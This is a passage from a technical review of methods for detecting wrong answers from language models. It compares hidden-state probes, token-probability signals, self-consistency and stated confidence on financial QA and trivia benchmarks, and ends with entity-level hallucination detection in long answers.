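| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 5% | 30% | 35% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 14% | 10% | 18% |

Qwen repeated 62% of its wrong answers in all eight resamples, Gemma 44% and Llama 13%. A detector based on disagreement would therefore miss most of Qwen's errors. Eight resamples don't cleanly separate errors that the model always repeats from those it sometimes varies, because an answer it would repeat 90% of the time has a 43% chance of appearing in all eight (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

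### The detectors and the inner cross-validation

The probe is the logistic regression described in the first section, trained on vectors from two-thirds of the way through the network, averaged over the generated tokens. The four output signals are the mean log-probability of all generated tokens, the mean and minimum log-probability of the tokens in the final answer, and P(True). Wang trains three kinds of classifier on these signals and reports the one with the highest AUROC over all answers, which favours this baseline. The output combination is trained on the same labels as the probe, so comparing the two separates the benefit of using activations from the benefit of training on labels. A stacked classifier combines the probe's score with the four output signals.

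For Qwen on FinQA, the stack works as follows:

1. Split the 6,105 answers into five folds and set one aside for testing, which leaves about 4,884 for training.
2. Split the training answers again, say into five parts. Train a probe on four parts and score the fifth, and repeat until every training answer has an out-of-fold score.
3. Fit the combining classifier on these scores and the four output signals.
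4. Train a final probe on all 4,884 answers, score the test fold with it, and pass the scores to the combining classifier.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with each of the other folds as the test fold.

Step 2 guards against overweighting the probe, which probably affected the results of Phillips and colleagues. Qwen's probe has 4,096 weights and fewer than 5,000 training answers, so it can fit those answers very closely. Suppose its AUROC is 0.99 on them but 0.786 on new answers, and the output combination has an AUROC of 0.705. If the two scores are uncorrelated within each class, the normal model fitted on the training answers gives the probe's score 4.3 times the weight of the output score, but the best ratio for new answers is 1.5. The wrong weights would lower the stack's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.81. The documentation for *StackingClassifier*, in the Python library scikit-learn, warns of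 a "very high risk of overfitting" in this situation.

The inner loop keeps the test labels from influencing the combining classifier's training data. With only ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the classifier could be fitted on the out-of-fold scores from four folds and tested on the fifth, but the probes that scored those four folds would have trained on the fifth.

### Results over all answers

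The table gives the AUROCs over confident and unsure answers together.

| Dataset and model | Best single output signal | Output combination | Probe | Stack | Self-consistency, eight resamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen | 0.692 | 0.705 | 0.786 | 0.794 | 0.651 |
| FinQA, Llama | 0.705 | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.792 | 0.820 |
| FinQA, Gemma | 0.657 | 0.724 | 0.776 | 0.796 | 0.724 |
| TAT-QA, Qwen | 0.725 | 0.735 | 0.732 | 0.752 | 0.689 |
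| TAT-QA, Llama | 0.726 | 0.758 | 0.751 | 0.781 | 0.839 |
| TAT-QA, Gemma | 0.696 | 0.704 | 0.733 | 0.714 | 0.770 |

On FinQA, the stack's AUROC is 0.04 to 0.09 higher than the output combination's. For Qwen, under the normal model, this gain raises the share of wrong answers caught at a 10% false positive rate from 30% to 45%. Most of the gain comes from the probe, and adding the output signals to it raises AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03. By the formula in the previous section, gains this small suggest a within-class correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 between the two scores.

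On TAT-QA, the probe and the output combination are statistically indistinguishable for all three models, and for Gemma the stack does worse than the probe alone. The probe had only about 910 training answers, which may partly explain the weaker result.

With Llama, self-consistency beats the stack on both datasets. It needs eight extra generations, but if the compute is available, it is probably the first method to try with a model like Llama. With Qwen on FinQA, self-consistency does worse than P(True).

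### Answers that the model repeats every time

Among the confident answers, self-consistency is useless by construction, since every answer scores 1. The other output signals also do badly.

| Dataset and model | Wrong answers | Best single output signal | Output combination | Probe | Probe's lead over best single signal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen | 1,137 | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.766 | 0.151 (0.125 to 0.178) |
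| FinQA, Llama | 329 | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.701 | 0.151 (0.098 to 0.201) |
| FinQA, Gemma | 861 | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.755 | 0.131 (0.101 to 0.160) |
| TAT-QA, Qwen | 74 | 0.629 | 0.642 | 0.687 | 0.058 (−0.034 to 0.118) |
| TAT-QA, Llama | 44 | 0.587 | 0.617 | 0.708 | 0.121 (−0.011 to 0.205) |
| TAT-QA, Gemma | 72 | 0.593 | 0.602 | 0.684 | 0.091 (0.002 to 0.164) |

On FinQA, the probe also outperforms the output combination by 0.11 to 0.16, with intervals that exclude zero. This is strong evidence that the vectors help detect confident errors in a way the output signals do not, even after training on labels. The TAT-QA differences are in the same direction but are too uncertain to add much evidence.

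An AUROC of 0.77 is still modest. About 23% of Qwen's confident FinQA answers are wrong. Of the 5% that the probe ranks as most suspicious, 79% are wrong, but a reviewer who checks only those finds just 17% of the confident errors. Checking the top 30% finds 60% of the errors, though more than half of the answers checked are correct.

The probe's advantage is smaller among the unsure answers. On FinQA, it beats the best single output signal by 0.05 to 0.06, but its lead over the output combination is clear only for Qwen. On TAT-QA, the output combination scores higher than the probe for all three models.

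Faulty answer keys matter most among the confident errors, because a model that gives the right answer nine times is counted as confidently wrong when the key is wrong. In *FinanceReasoning*, Tang, E and colleagues (2025) corrected 6.9% of the answers in a test set derived from FinQA. If Wang's key had faults at the same rate, spread evenly over the questions, about a quarter of Qwen's confident errors would be right answers. The true share is probably lower. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) attributes only 7 of 100 FinQA errors to problems with the question or the key, and some of the corrections by Tang and colleagues may concern differences in units or rounding, which do not count as errors under Wang's rule. Random faults in the key would shrink the probe's measured lead, but the lead would grow if the probe had learned which kinds of question have wrong keys.

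### Which mistakes the probe finds

FinQA includes the calculation behind each reference answer, so Wang could sort the confident errors automatically. The table's examples are invented mistakes on the Garmin question, and each range covers the models with at least 20 errors of that type.

| Type | Example | Share of confident errors | AUROC, probe | AUROC, output combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
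| Computation | Multiplying instead of dividing | 38–53% | 0.70–0.74 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Selection | Using the 2004 option value, $7.28 | 27–38% | 0.66–0.76 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Sign | 399.7 | 11–12% | 0.74–0.81 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Scale | −39.97 | 3–4% | 0.72–0.73 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Abstention | "The filing does not provide this figure" | 4–10% | 0.83–0.98 | 0.84–0.96 |

The output signals perform close to chance on computation and sign errors, probably because once a model has chosen the wrong formula, the remaining tokens are predictable and have high probabilities. Both detectors classify the abstentions easily, and these hardly affect the comparison. Without them, the probe's lead over the best single signal is 0.12 to 0.16.

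### How much of the signal is there before the answer

Wang also trains a probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. On the confident FinQA answers, this probe's AUROC is 0.70 to 0.73. Also using activations from the answer raises the AUROC by about 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma, with no measurable gain for Llama. Much of the probe's advantage is therefore available from the question and the filing alone.

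This could mean that the activations contain an advance sign that the model will fail, or just that the probe detects hard questions. Kirin found that hidden states added little when comparing answers to different logic puzzles, once the baseline included each puzzle's difficulty. Wang has no such baseline and doesn't compare answers to the same question.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested probes on competition maths problems. Their probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.953 across problems. On 18 problems with both right and wrong solutions, the average risk score was 0.55 standard deviations higher for the wrong ones, which is equivalent to an AUROC of only about 0.65 if the scores are normally distributed. Using the probe to choose the best of twelve solutions gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75%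 for a majority vote. For a larger model, the probe did no better than a random choice. Such a probe may be good at flagging questions that a model will get wrong but poor at telling right from wrong answers to the same question.

### The controls

TAT-QA has about four questions per document. If questions were split randomly into five folds, 99% of those in a group of four would have another question from the same document in the training data. A probe could then learn which filings the model does badly on and recognise them in the test set. Wang puts all questions on a document into the same fold, and found that splitting questions without regard to document inflated AUROC by up to 0.03. The bootstrap also resamples whole documents.

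In another control, Wang shuffled the labels before training, and the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.5, as expected if no information leaks from the test set into the training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a related but stricter test, in which the arbitrary labels follow a pattern that a probe can memorise. On a grammar task, a small neural network reached 97.3% accuracy with the real labels and 92.8% with the arbitrary ones, while a linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%. This is a reason to prefer linear probes, which are less able to learn a task by memorising.

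Shuffling the labels can't reveal whether a probe relies on superficial features of the text, because it also breaks the link between those features and the labels. To test for this, Wang trained a probe on vectors from a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and its AUROC was still 0.625. A random network gives similar vectors to similar text, so a probe can use the topic or vocabulary to learn which kinds of question tend to be answered incorrectly. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews earlier evidence of this effect, and *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports scores of 0.60 to 0.68 for features from untrained models, against 0.76 to 0.84 for trained ones. Wang therefore recommends comparing the probe's AUROC with about 0.63 instead of 0.5. This figure is rough, because it comes from a pilot with 800 questions that did not group the folds by document.

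The embedding-layer baseline is more informative. Before the first layer, each token's vector depends only on the token itself, so the average over an answer mostly records which words and digits it contains. In Wang's comparison of layers, a probe on these averages reached 0.67 to 0.70 on FinQA, about as good as the best single output signal. The network's processing adds about 0.09. Wang doesn't report this baseline for the confident answers, so some of the probe's 0.13 to 0.15 lead on those answers may come from superficial text features that the output signals don't capture.

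Wang did not test a classifier that reads the text, so it is unclear how much of the probe's advantage one would remove. On maths, Yuan and colleagues found a large gap from the first step of the reasoning, where their probe had an AUROC of 0.79 (interval 0.63 to 0.84) and a classifier based on word frequencies had 0.59. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) used a stronger text classifier and found a much smaller gap, with 0.814 for the probe and 0.778 for the text classifier on a model with 4 billion parameters. Adding the probe's score to the text classifier raised its AUROC by 0.037. If financial answers are similar, a good text classifier would remove much of the probe's advantage, but probably not all of it.

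The probe also usually loses its advantage on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Training on FinQA and testing on TAT-QA, or the reverse, lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below what the output signals achieve on the test dataset. This happened even though both datasets contain numerical questions about company filings, so a bank that wanted to use such a probe should expect to label answers to its own questions.

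### Errors caught on a fixed review budget

A company can have people check only some of the answers. Wang ranks all the FinQA answers by each detector's score and counts the errors in the riskiest 20%. Checking a random 20% of the answers would catch 20% of the errors on average. The table gives the share of errors that each method catches.

| Model | Errors counted | P(True) | Output combination | Probe before the answer | Probe | Two-stage |
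|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | All | 37% | 38% | 38% | 45% | 45% |
| Qwen | Confident | 23% | 25% | 38% | 40% | 38% |
| Llama | All | 36% | 38% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama | Confident | 7% | 11% | 30% | 26% | 16% |
| Gemma | All | 32% | 38% | 39% | 44% | 45% |
| Gemma | Confident | 22% | 22% | 34% | 33% | 34% |

Out of 1,000 answers from Qwen, about 301 are wrong. A reviewer who checks 200 of the 1,000 answers finds about 60 errors if the answers are selected at random, 111 if they are selected with P(True), and 135 if they are selected with the probe. The probe's gain over P(True) is 7.5 percentage points, with an interval of 3.4 to 11.6. Even with the probe, 166 errors remain among the 800 unchecked answers, so about one in five of those is wrong.

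For Llama, the probe catches no more errors than the output combination, because most of Llama's errors have low output confidence. P(True) catches only 7% of Llama's confident errors, far fewer than a random selection would, because nearly all the answers it flags within the budget have low output confidence.

The two-stage policy first spends part of the budget on the answers that the output combination ranks as riskiest, then the rest on those the probe ranks as riskiest. Wang chose the split on one half of the data and tested it on the other. The policy caught only 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points more errors than the probe alone, with intervals that include zero. Wang concludes that ranking by the probe's score is the simplest choice. That is reasonable for Qwen and Gemma, but the comparison leaves out the stack, which might do better than a fixed split. The stack had the highest AUROC on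 FinQA for all three models among the detectors that need no resampling.

Reviewers also need a source independent of the passages given to the model. *FinVeriQA* (2026) tested financial questions with wrong figures placed in otherwise plausible passages. Accuracy fell from 50% to zero, while agreement among five samples barely changed, at 0.55 and 0.59. Checking the answers against the same passages flagged only 35% of them, because the passages contained the same wrong figures. A probe may well miss these errors too, since the model copies the figure correctly and the mistake is in the passage.

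### Certain and wrong despite knowing the answer

Wang's confident errors occur both on questions that the models could never answer and on questions that they might get right with a different prompt. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, isolated the second kind with trivia questions. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, asked each one again after a chatty introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers.

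These errors were classed as certain or uncertain using three measures: the probability of the first answer token, its margin over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. The threshold for each measure was chosen to best separate errors from correct answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the certain side of the threshold.

If the two groups overlap, some errors will fall on the wrong side of any threshold, so this percentage is not surprising by itself. In one case, the threshold was a probability of only 0.5. The better evidence is that confident errors tend to recur. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the confident errors under two different introductions overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Tuning a model to follow instructions seems to make the problem worse. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability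 of at least 0.5, while a similar share of the tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), found such errors with more ordinary prompts. When a prompt asked Llama to be truthful and meticulously accurate, its answer for the national animal of Greenland changed from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. *HACK* also compared ways of deciding when a model should abstain. Methods based on certainty worked well on errors in general but much worse on errors the model made with certainty, while a logistic regression on the model's vectors did almost equally well on both. This agrees with Wang's result, although the task and the definition of confidence were different.

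Probes do lose some accuracy on repeated errors, though. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well detectors could separate correct answers from errors that a model repeated in all 15 resamples. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54. It can fall below 0.5 because the correct answers did not have to be unanimous, so many of them looked less certain than the errors. Probes reached 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied between samples. These figures and Wang's show only a partial decline, whereas *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) argues that methods based on fixed internal vectors "fail fundamentally" on such errors.

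Tan and colleagues also found that repeated errors stayed about as common as models grew to 70 billion parameters or more, while other errors became much rarer. Repeated errors may therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes of models bigger than Wang's. Different models seldom repeat the same errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. Adding a probe on a second model's vectors raised AUROC on the repeated errors in all eight cases, to between 0.81 and 0.93.

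## Stated confidence and the internal signal behind it

Wang's output signals were token probabilities and P(True). A user can also ask the model for a confidence rating, which requires only a chat interface. But people who can run a probe can normally get token probabilities too, so for them a stated rating is worth collecting only if it adds information that the probe and the probabilities lack.

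### A signal at the token after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced where the confidence rating comes from in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Their prompt contains a trivia question and the model's earlier answer, for example "form" as the name for a hare's nest, followed by a line break and instructions to rate the answer on ten levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". At the line break, the model has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. If the vector there influences the rating, the model must have formed a confidence signal before it processed the request.

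Activation patching tests this by damaging the model's input and then repairing one vector:

1. Run the prompt normally and save the vectors.
2. Run it again with the answer's input vectors replaced by averages from other prompts. The model can no longer tell what the answer was, and its rating falls to the lowest level.
3. Repeat the damaged run, but put one saved vector back at a single token and layer, and measure how much of the original rating returns.

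Restoring the line break's vector at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's vector recovered none (−1.4%). Restoring the vector of the prompt's last token recovered nearly all of it, but only after layer 30. This is expected, since the model computes the rating directly from that vector. The order of the layers suggests that the signal forms at the line break and then moves to the end of the prompt.

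Kumaran and colleagues moved the line break's vector from one question to another to test whether it holds confidence or just the answer, which patching alone can't show. A vector from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and a vector from a high-confidence question raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between questions with similar ratings. In a version with a very short prompt, they also stopped the last token from attending to the line break, which changed about 21% of the ratings. Stopping it from attending to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did.

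Recovery was 24.3%, so other routes may also contribute. Kumaran and colleagues describe this route as dominant but not exclusive. They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and, for the most part, in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

The rating also reflects more than token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and the vector at the line break explained a further 38%. This extra information may not concern correctness. In the same study, the ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, while the mean log-probability reached 0.75. The researchers also trained a correctness probe, but they plot its AUROC by layer without stating a value.

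### The model's verdict and the truth

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same vector predicts what the model does next. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, 75.5% of them correctly, and rated each answer. The researchers then showed it each answer again, asked whether it was correct, yes or no, and then asked for a second answer.

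Stated confidence predicted whether the first answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.74, and log-probability did so with 0.76. The paper reports no probe for this target. The probe's much higher scores on the model's own answers, up to 0.986, are for other targets. The table compares a probe on the line break's vector at layer 30 with a combination of output signals.

| What the score has to predict | Answers included | Output signals combined | Probe |
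|---|---|---|---|
| The model endorses its first answer | All | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The model endorses its first answer | Wrong first answers | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| The second answer is correct | All | Not reported | 0.891 |
| The second answer is correct | Wrong first answers | 0.724 | 0.751 |
| The second answer is correct | Wrong first answers that the model changed | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The first two rows measure how well each score predicts the model's verdict, not how well it detects wrong answers. Gemma endorsed 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so a probe that predicted every verdict perfectly would miss 68% of the wrong answers. The baseline in the first row also includes whether the answer was correct, information that no deployed detector would have.

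Used as a detector, the verdict itself catches 32% of wrong answers at a false positive rate of 2%. Because it has only two possible scores, its AUROC is (1 + 0.32 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.65, well below log-probability's 0.76. But under the normal model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.76 would catch only about 15% of wrong answers at the same false positive rate, less than half as many as the verdict catches.

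The probe's score is graded, so it should rank answers better than the bare verdict. Its correlation with correctness was 0.46, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.80 under the normal model, though the scores are unlikely to be normally distributed. The score's correlation with the strength of the verdict was much higher, at 0.91. Since the verdict prompt is nearly the same as the one for P(True), this probe is mostly a way to approximate P(True) without another pass through the model.

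The third row of the table is the most relevant to detection. A probe trained to predict whether the second answer would be correct reached 0.891 over all questions. Gemma changed about half of its wrong answers and very few of its correct ones, so the second answer was usually the same as the first. A probe trained on the correctness of the first answer would therefore probably score well above 0.76. The size of the gain is unknown without a matching score for the output signals, and part of the probe's score may come from detecting which questions are hard.

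Patching gave similar results for the verdicts and the ratings. Damaging the answer's input vectors reduced the separation between the verdicts on right and wrong answers from 1.17 to 0.09 standard deviations, and restoring the line break's vector at layer 30 brought it back to 0.89. But replacing that vector with an average in an undamaged run had no effect. Replacing both the line break's vector and the last answer token's vector did more harm than replacing the last answer token's vector alone, which suggests that the two tokens hold overlapping information. A detector that already uses the last answer token may therefore gain little from adding the line break.

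### Ratings that follow commitment

If the internal signal predicts the model's later verdict better than it predicts whether the answer is correct, the stated rating might do the same. Kumaran (2026) tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, using four models without a reasoning step, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from two datasets and rated its answers. Later, it had to either show each answer to an imaginary user or say "I don't know".

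Across the eight combinations of model and dataset, ratings on the ten-level scale separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65. The probability of the chosen option did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. But the ratings predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26. For option probabilities, this difference was mostly close to zero.

If a model withholds every answer it rates below some threshold, the rating will predict the decision very well even if it is purely an estimate of correctness. To test whether this explained the result, Kumaran removed the part of the rating that a linear regression could predict from the option probability. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, about chance. Kumaran also did the reverse, removing the part of the option probability that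 could be predicted from the rating, and the remainder predicted correctness with a median AUROC of 0.69.

This argument makes the disputable assumption that the option probability captures most of the model's evidence about the answer. The assumption matters little for building a detector, because these ratings add almost no information about correctness once the detector includes token probabilities. When Kumaran put the option probability and two kinds of rating into one regression for correctness, the median share of explained variation unique to the ratings was about 2%.

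Reasoning models may be an exception. After a long chain of reasoning, the final answer often has a probability close to 1, even if the chain contains doubts. Kumaran could compare the two signals in seven combinations of reasoning model and dataset, and the rating predicted correctness better in four of them. The case for including the rating in a detector is therefore stronger for these models.

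Kumaran also trained a correctness probe on Gemma 4, using the vector just after the answer to four-option questions. It reached an AUROC of about 0.66, the same as a regression on the option probability and both kinds of rating. A probe for the later decision reached 0.94 at the same position, 0.12 more than the output signals, so the vector holds a lot of information about that decision that the output lacks.

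Combining the two signals could still help. Two detectors with AUROCs of 0.66 each would together reach 0.72 by the earlier formula for correlated scores if their scores were uncorrelated within each class, and 0.68 if the correlation were 0.5. Kumaran did not measure the combination, so the gain for Gemma 4 is unknown.

### What orthogonal directions show

The correctness probe and the decision probe in Gemma 4 had almost perpendicular weight vectors, with a cosine of −0.01. Miao and Ungar (2026) report a similar result in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. According to Tran (2026) in *Not One Belief*, the direction of their linear probe for accuracy is nearly orthogonal to the direction behind stated confidence.

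It is tempting to conclude that the two signals are independent and would combine well. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal, and the angle between two weight vectors does not determine how similar their scores are. For weights w₁ and w₂, and with Σ as the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the scores is

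corr = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √[(w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂)].

Suppose one probe uses only the first entry of a vector and another uses only the second. Their directions are orthogonal, but if the two entries have a correlation of 0.8 across answers, so do the scores, and combining them would add much less than the angle suggests. For a detector, the correlation within each class is still what matters.

Near-orthogonality is still some evidence that models do not take their ratings directly from the accuracy information that a probe finds. Miao and Ungar brought the stated ratings closer to the probe's estimates with steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's activations while it runs. Fine-tuning could aim at the same result, and Kumaran argues that training should target the internal signal after the answer as well as the wording of the model's confidence report. If a model reliably stated the probe's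 estimate, users could get estimates as good as the probe's through an ordinary chat interface, and combining the rating with the probe would add nothing because the two scores would be the same.

### Coarse ratings and ties

Another weakness of stated ratings is that models use few of the available values. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on factual and maths questions. Of 15,000 ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Larger models can be worse. In Kumaran's study, Gemma 4 rated its confidence at exactly 100 for more than 98% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions.

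Ties count as half, which moves AUROC towards 0.5. More than half of the answers to those MMLU-Pro questions were wrong, so even if every rating below 100 had gone to a wrong answer, at most 4% of the wrong answers would have had one. The AUROC would then have been about 0.52.

A less extreme case shows how much information rounding can destroy. Suppose a model's internal confidence has an AUROC of 0.80 under the normal model, but the model states only "high" or "low". With the dividing line in the best place, the AUROC of the stated rating is 0.72. If the model says "low" so rarely that only 5% of correct answers and 32.5% of wrong ones get that rating, the AUROC is

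(1 + 0.325 − 0.05) / 2 ≈ 0.64.

The ROC curve then has a single point between its two ends. A team that wants to review the riskiest 2% of answers can only pick at random from the "low" group.

A probe can help most by breaking these ties. In the same example, both answers are rated "high" in 64% of all pairs of a wrong and a correct answer. If a probe orders 70% of those tied pairs correctly, using it only to break these ties raises the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.77. Token probabilities can break ties too. A developer who can see the probability of each possible rating can average the ratings, weighted by those probabilities, instead of using only the stated rating.

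Changing the question is a less promising way to get a finer scale, because the answers depend so much on the format. Besides numerical ratings, Ghosh and colleagues asked the models to choose one of five verbal labels, and separately to answer or pass, with a penalty for wrong answers. The rank correlations between the three formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. The models chose to pass on 27% of the answers with a numerical rating of 90 or more.

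They then compared ratings based on the five labels with a probe and with agreement among ten samples, on 842 questions that had all three signals. The Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.171 for the ratings, 0.152 for the probe and 0.147 for agreement. The ratings had the lowest calibration error, but largely because they stayed close to the overall success rate. A forecaster who gives every answer that same rate is well calibrated but cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to the probe because it was trained to predict disagreement between samples rather than wrong answers.

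### A probe with the wrong training target

The target of a probe matters even more in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026). The paper tests small Qwen and Llama models on multi-step arithmetic problems with an error placed in an earlier step, such as 3 + 3 in place of 3 × 3. A linear probe on the model's activations distinguished chains with such an error from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model configurations. Its AUROC stayed above 0.91 on types of error that were not in its training data.

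The same probe could not predict whether the error would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53. When the models had to state a confidence, they gave only two values, one near the bottom of the scale and one near the top. Goel and colleagues report that answers in the two groups were wrong about equally often, although they give no figures. If the error rates were exactly equal, the ratings would have an AUROC of 0.5.

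They interpret these results as a gap between what a model encodes and what it outputs. The ratings result fits that interpretation, but the probe's poor result has a simpler explanation. The probe was trained to separate corrupted chains from clean ones, while the test of whether it could predict failure used only corrupted chains. Nearly all of these get a high score, and the probe was not trained to rank harmful errors above harmless ones. A probe trained on wrong final answers might have done better, but the study doesn't include one.

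The test of failure is also imprecise. It counts only problems that a model solved without the planted error and got wrong with it, and the models solved at most 31% of the clean problems. With about 86 problems per model, the standard error of the AUROC is at least 0.07, so the test could easily have missed a modest ability to predict failure.

Still, the study is a useful warning about high AUROCs. A monitor that flags corrupted context can be useful, for instance in an agent that reuses its own earlier output, but its operator should not expect it to identify wrong answers. When the researchers had a model regenerate the suspect step, the share of chains the probe flagged fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve to match.

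### Joining a rating to a probe

None of the three papers by Kumaran and colleagues trains a detector on both stated confidence and a correctness probe and tests it on the answer the model has just rated. Neither do Ghosh and colleagues or Goel and colleagues. The closest test, in the study of error correction, used the 1,764 questions that Gemma 3 first got wrong. A regression on log-probability, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict predicted, with an AUROC of 0.724, whether the second answer would be correct. Adding the probe's score raised the AUROC to 0.760, but the probe alone reached 0.751.

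The gain over the output signals is statistically clear, and the probe alone provides nearly all of it. The gain is weak evidence about detection in practice, because a user can't restrict a detector to questions the model got wrong. The output signals also included the verdict, so the result doesn't show how much the stated rating contributed. A direct test would compare a detector trained on the probe and token probabilities with one that also uses the rating, on the same held-out answers.

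Tests of a detector meant for a chatbot should include follow-up questions. Tran measured four signals over short conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. When the user simply asked again, accuracy and P(True) barely changed, but stated confidence fell and the likelihood of the answer often rose. A probe trained on the correctness of first answers gave higher scores both to answers that stayed wrong and to answers that changed from wrong to right.

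On this model, the probe followed the answer that the model was settling on, whether or not it was true. The probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose on 79 of the 80 questions that the model still got wrong after the user asked again. The pattern held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B but not for four of the other models. Even so, a detector trained on first answers needs a separate check before anyone relies on it later in a conversation. Adding stated confidence might correct the probe after a repeated question, since the two signals moved in opposite directions. But a rating that falls with every further message would also flag correct answers that the model has merely repeated.

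## Long answers: scoring each name, date and claim

The detectors in the previous sections mostly give each answer one score. That works for a trivia question, but a long answer can be mostly right and still contain several invented details. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, asked Llama-3.1-8B for the background of *Riley v. California*, a US Supreme Court case about searching mobile phones. The model got the case citation, Riley's name and the city right. But it dated a shooting to April 2010 instead of August 2009, named the victim Jonathan M. Madero though sources call him Webster, and described the seized phone as a BlackBerry Curve 8330, which a fact-checking model could not confirm.

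A single high risk score for a long answer would lead readers to distrust all of it, including the parts that are right. It would also be a poor filter, because most long answers contain a mistake. If an answer states 20 facts and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 88%. *HalluEntity*, a dataset of 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5, therefore marks errors entity by entity.

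### Labelling entities with web search

Obeso and colleagues collected long answers to thousands of prompts about specialist topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. Each prompt asked for as many specific details as possible, which encourages a model to invent some. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities (names, dates, places, quantities and citations), searched the web for each one and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". To be labelled "Supported", an entity had to be real and correct in its context. Entities with either of the other two labels count as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail can be misclassified.

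To test the labels, the researchers planted 904 errors in rephrased Wikipedia passages. The pipeline found 81% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities it checked. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50.

Many errors lie in the relation between entities. "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" can be false even though the academy and the year are both real. The pipeline sometimes marks the whole phrase, but half of its spans are five tokens or shorter, and it probably misses many false relations between real entities.

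### From entity labels to token scores

Every token inside a hallucinated entity gets the label 1, and every other token gets 0. The linear probe is a logistic regression on each token's residual-stream vector, taken 95% of the way through the network. It gives token i a probability pᵢ, and an entity's score is the highest pᵢ among its tokens.

The maximum matters because an entity is often longer than the mistake. In "born in 2002", only the final "02" may be wrong, and training every token towards 1 would teach the probe to react to "born in". The training loss therefore has two parts:

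L = (1 − ω) · Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σₛ ℓ(yₛ, maxᵢ∈ₛ pᵢ).

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, i runs over tokens and s over entities. Tokens inside entities have a weight wᵢ of 10 and all others have a weight of 1, since tokens outside entities are far more common. Training starts with ω = 0, so that every token provides feedback, and gradually raises ω to 1. At ω = 1, one high-scoring token is enough for a hallucinated entity, but every token of a correct entity must score low.

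The stronger version of the probe also trains LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the model's weights in the layers below the probe. These let the model compute features that help detection but also change what it writes. With the default settings, the adapted Llama-3.1-8B won only 34% of comparisons with the original model's answers, and its accuracy on MMLU fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. A penalty that keeps the adapted model's next-token probabilities close to the original's removed both drops in quality and lowered AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

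### Results against output signals

The table shows AUROC, then recall at a 10% false positive rate, for Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact contains general factual prompts, and HealthBench contains medical prompts that were not used in training.

| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.706 / 30% | 0.645 / 24% | 0.812 / 50% |
| Token entropy | 0.712 / 30% | 0.647 / 24% | 0.842 / 55% |
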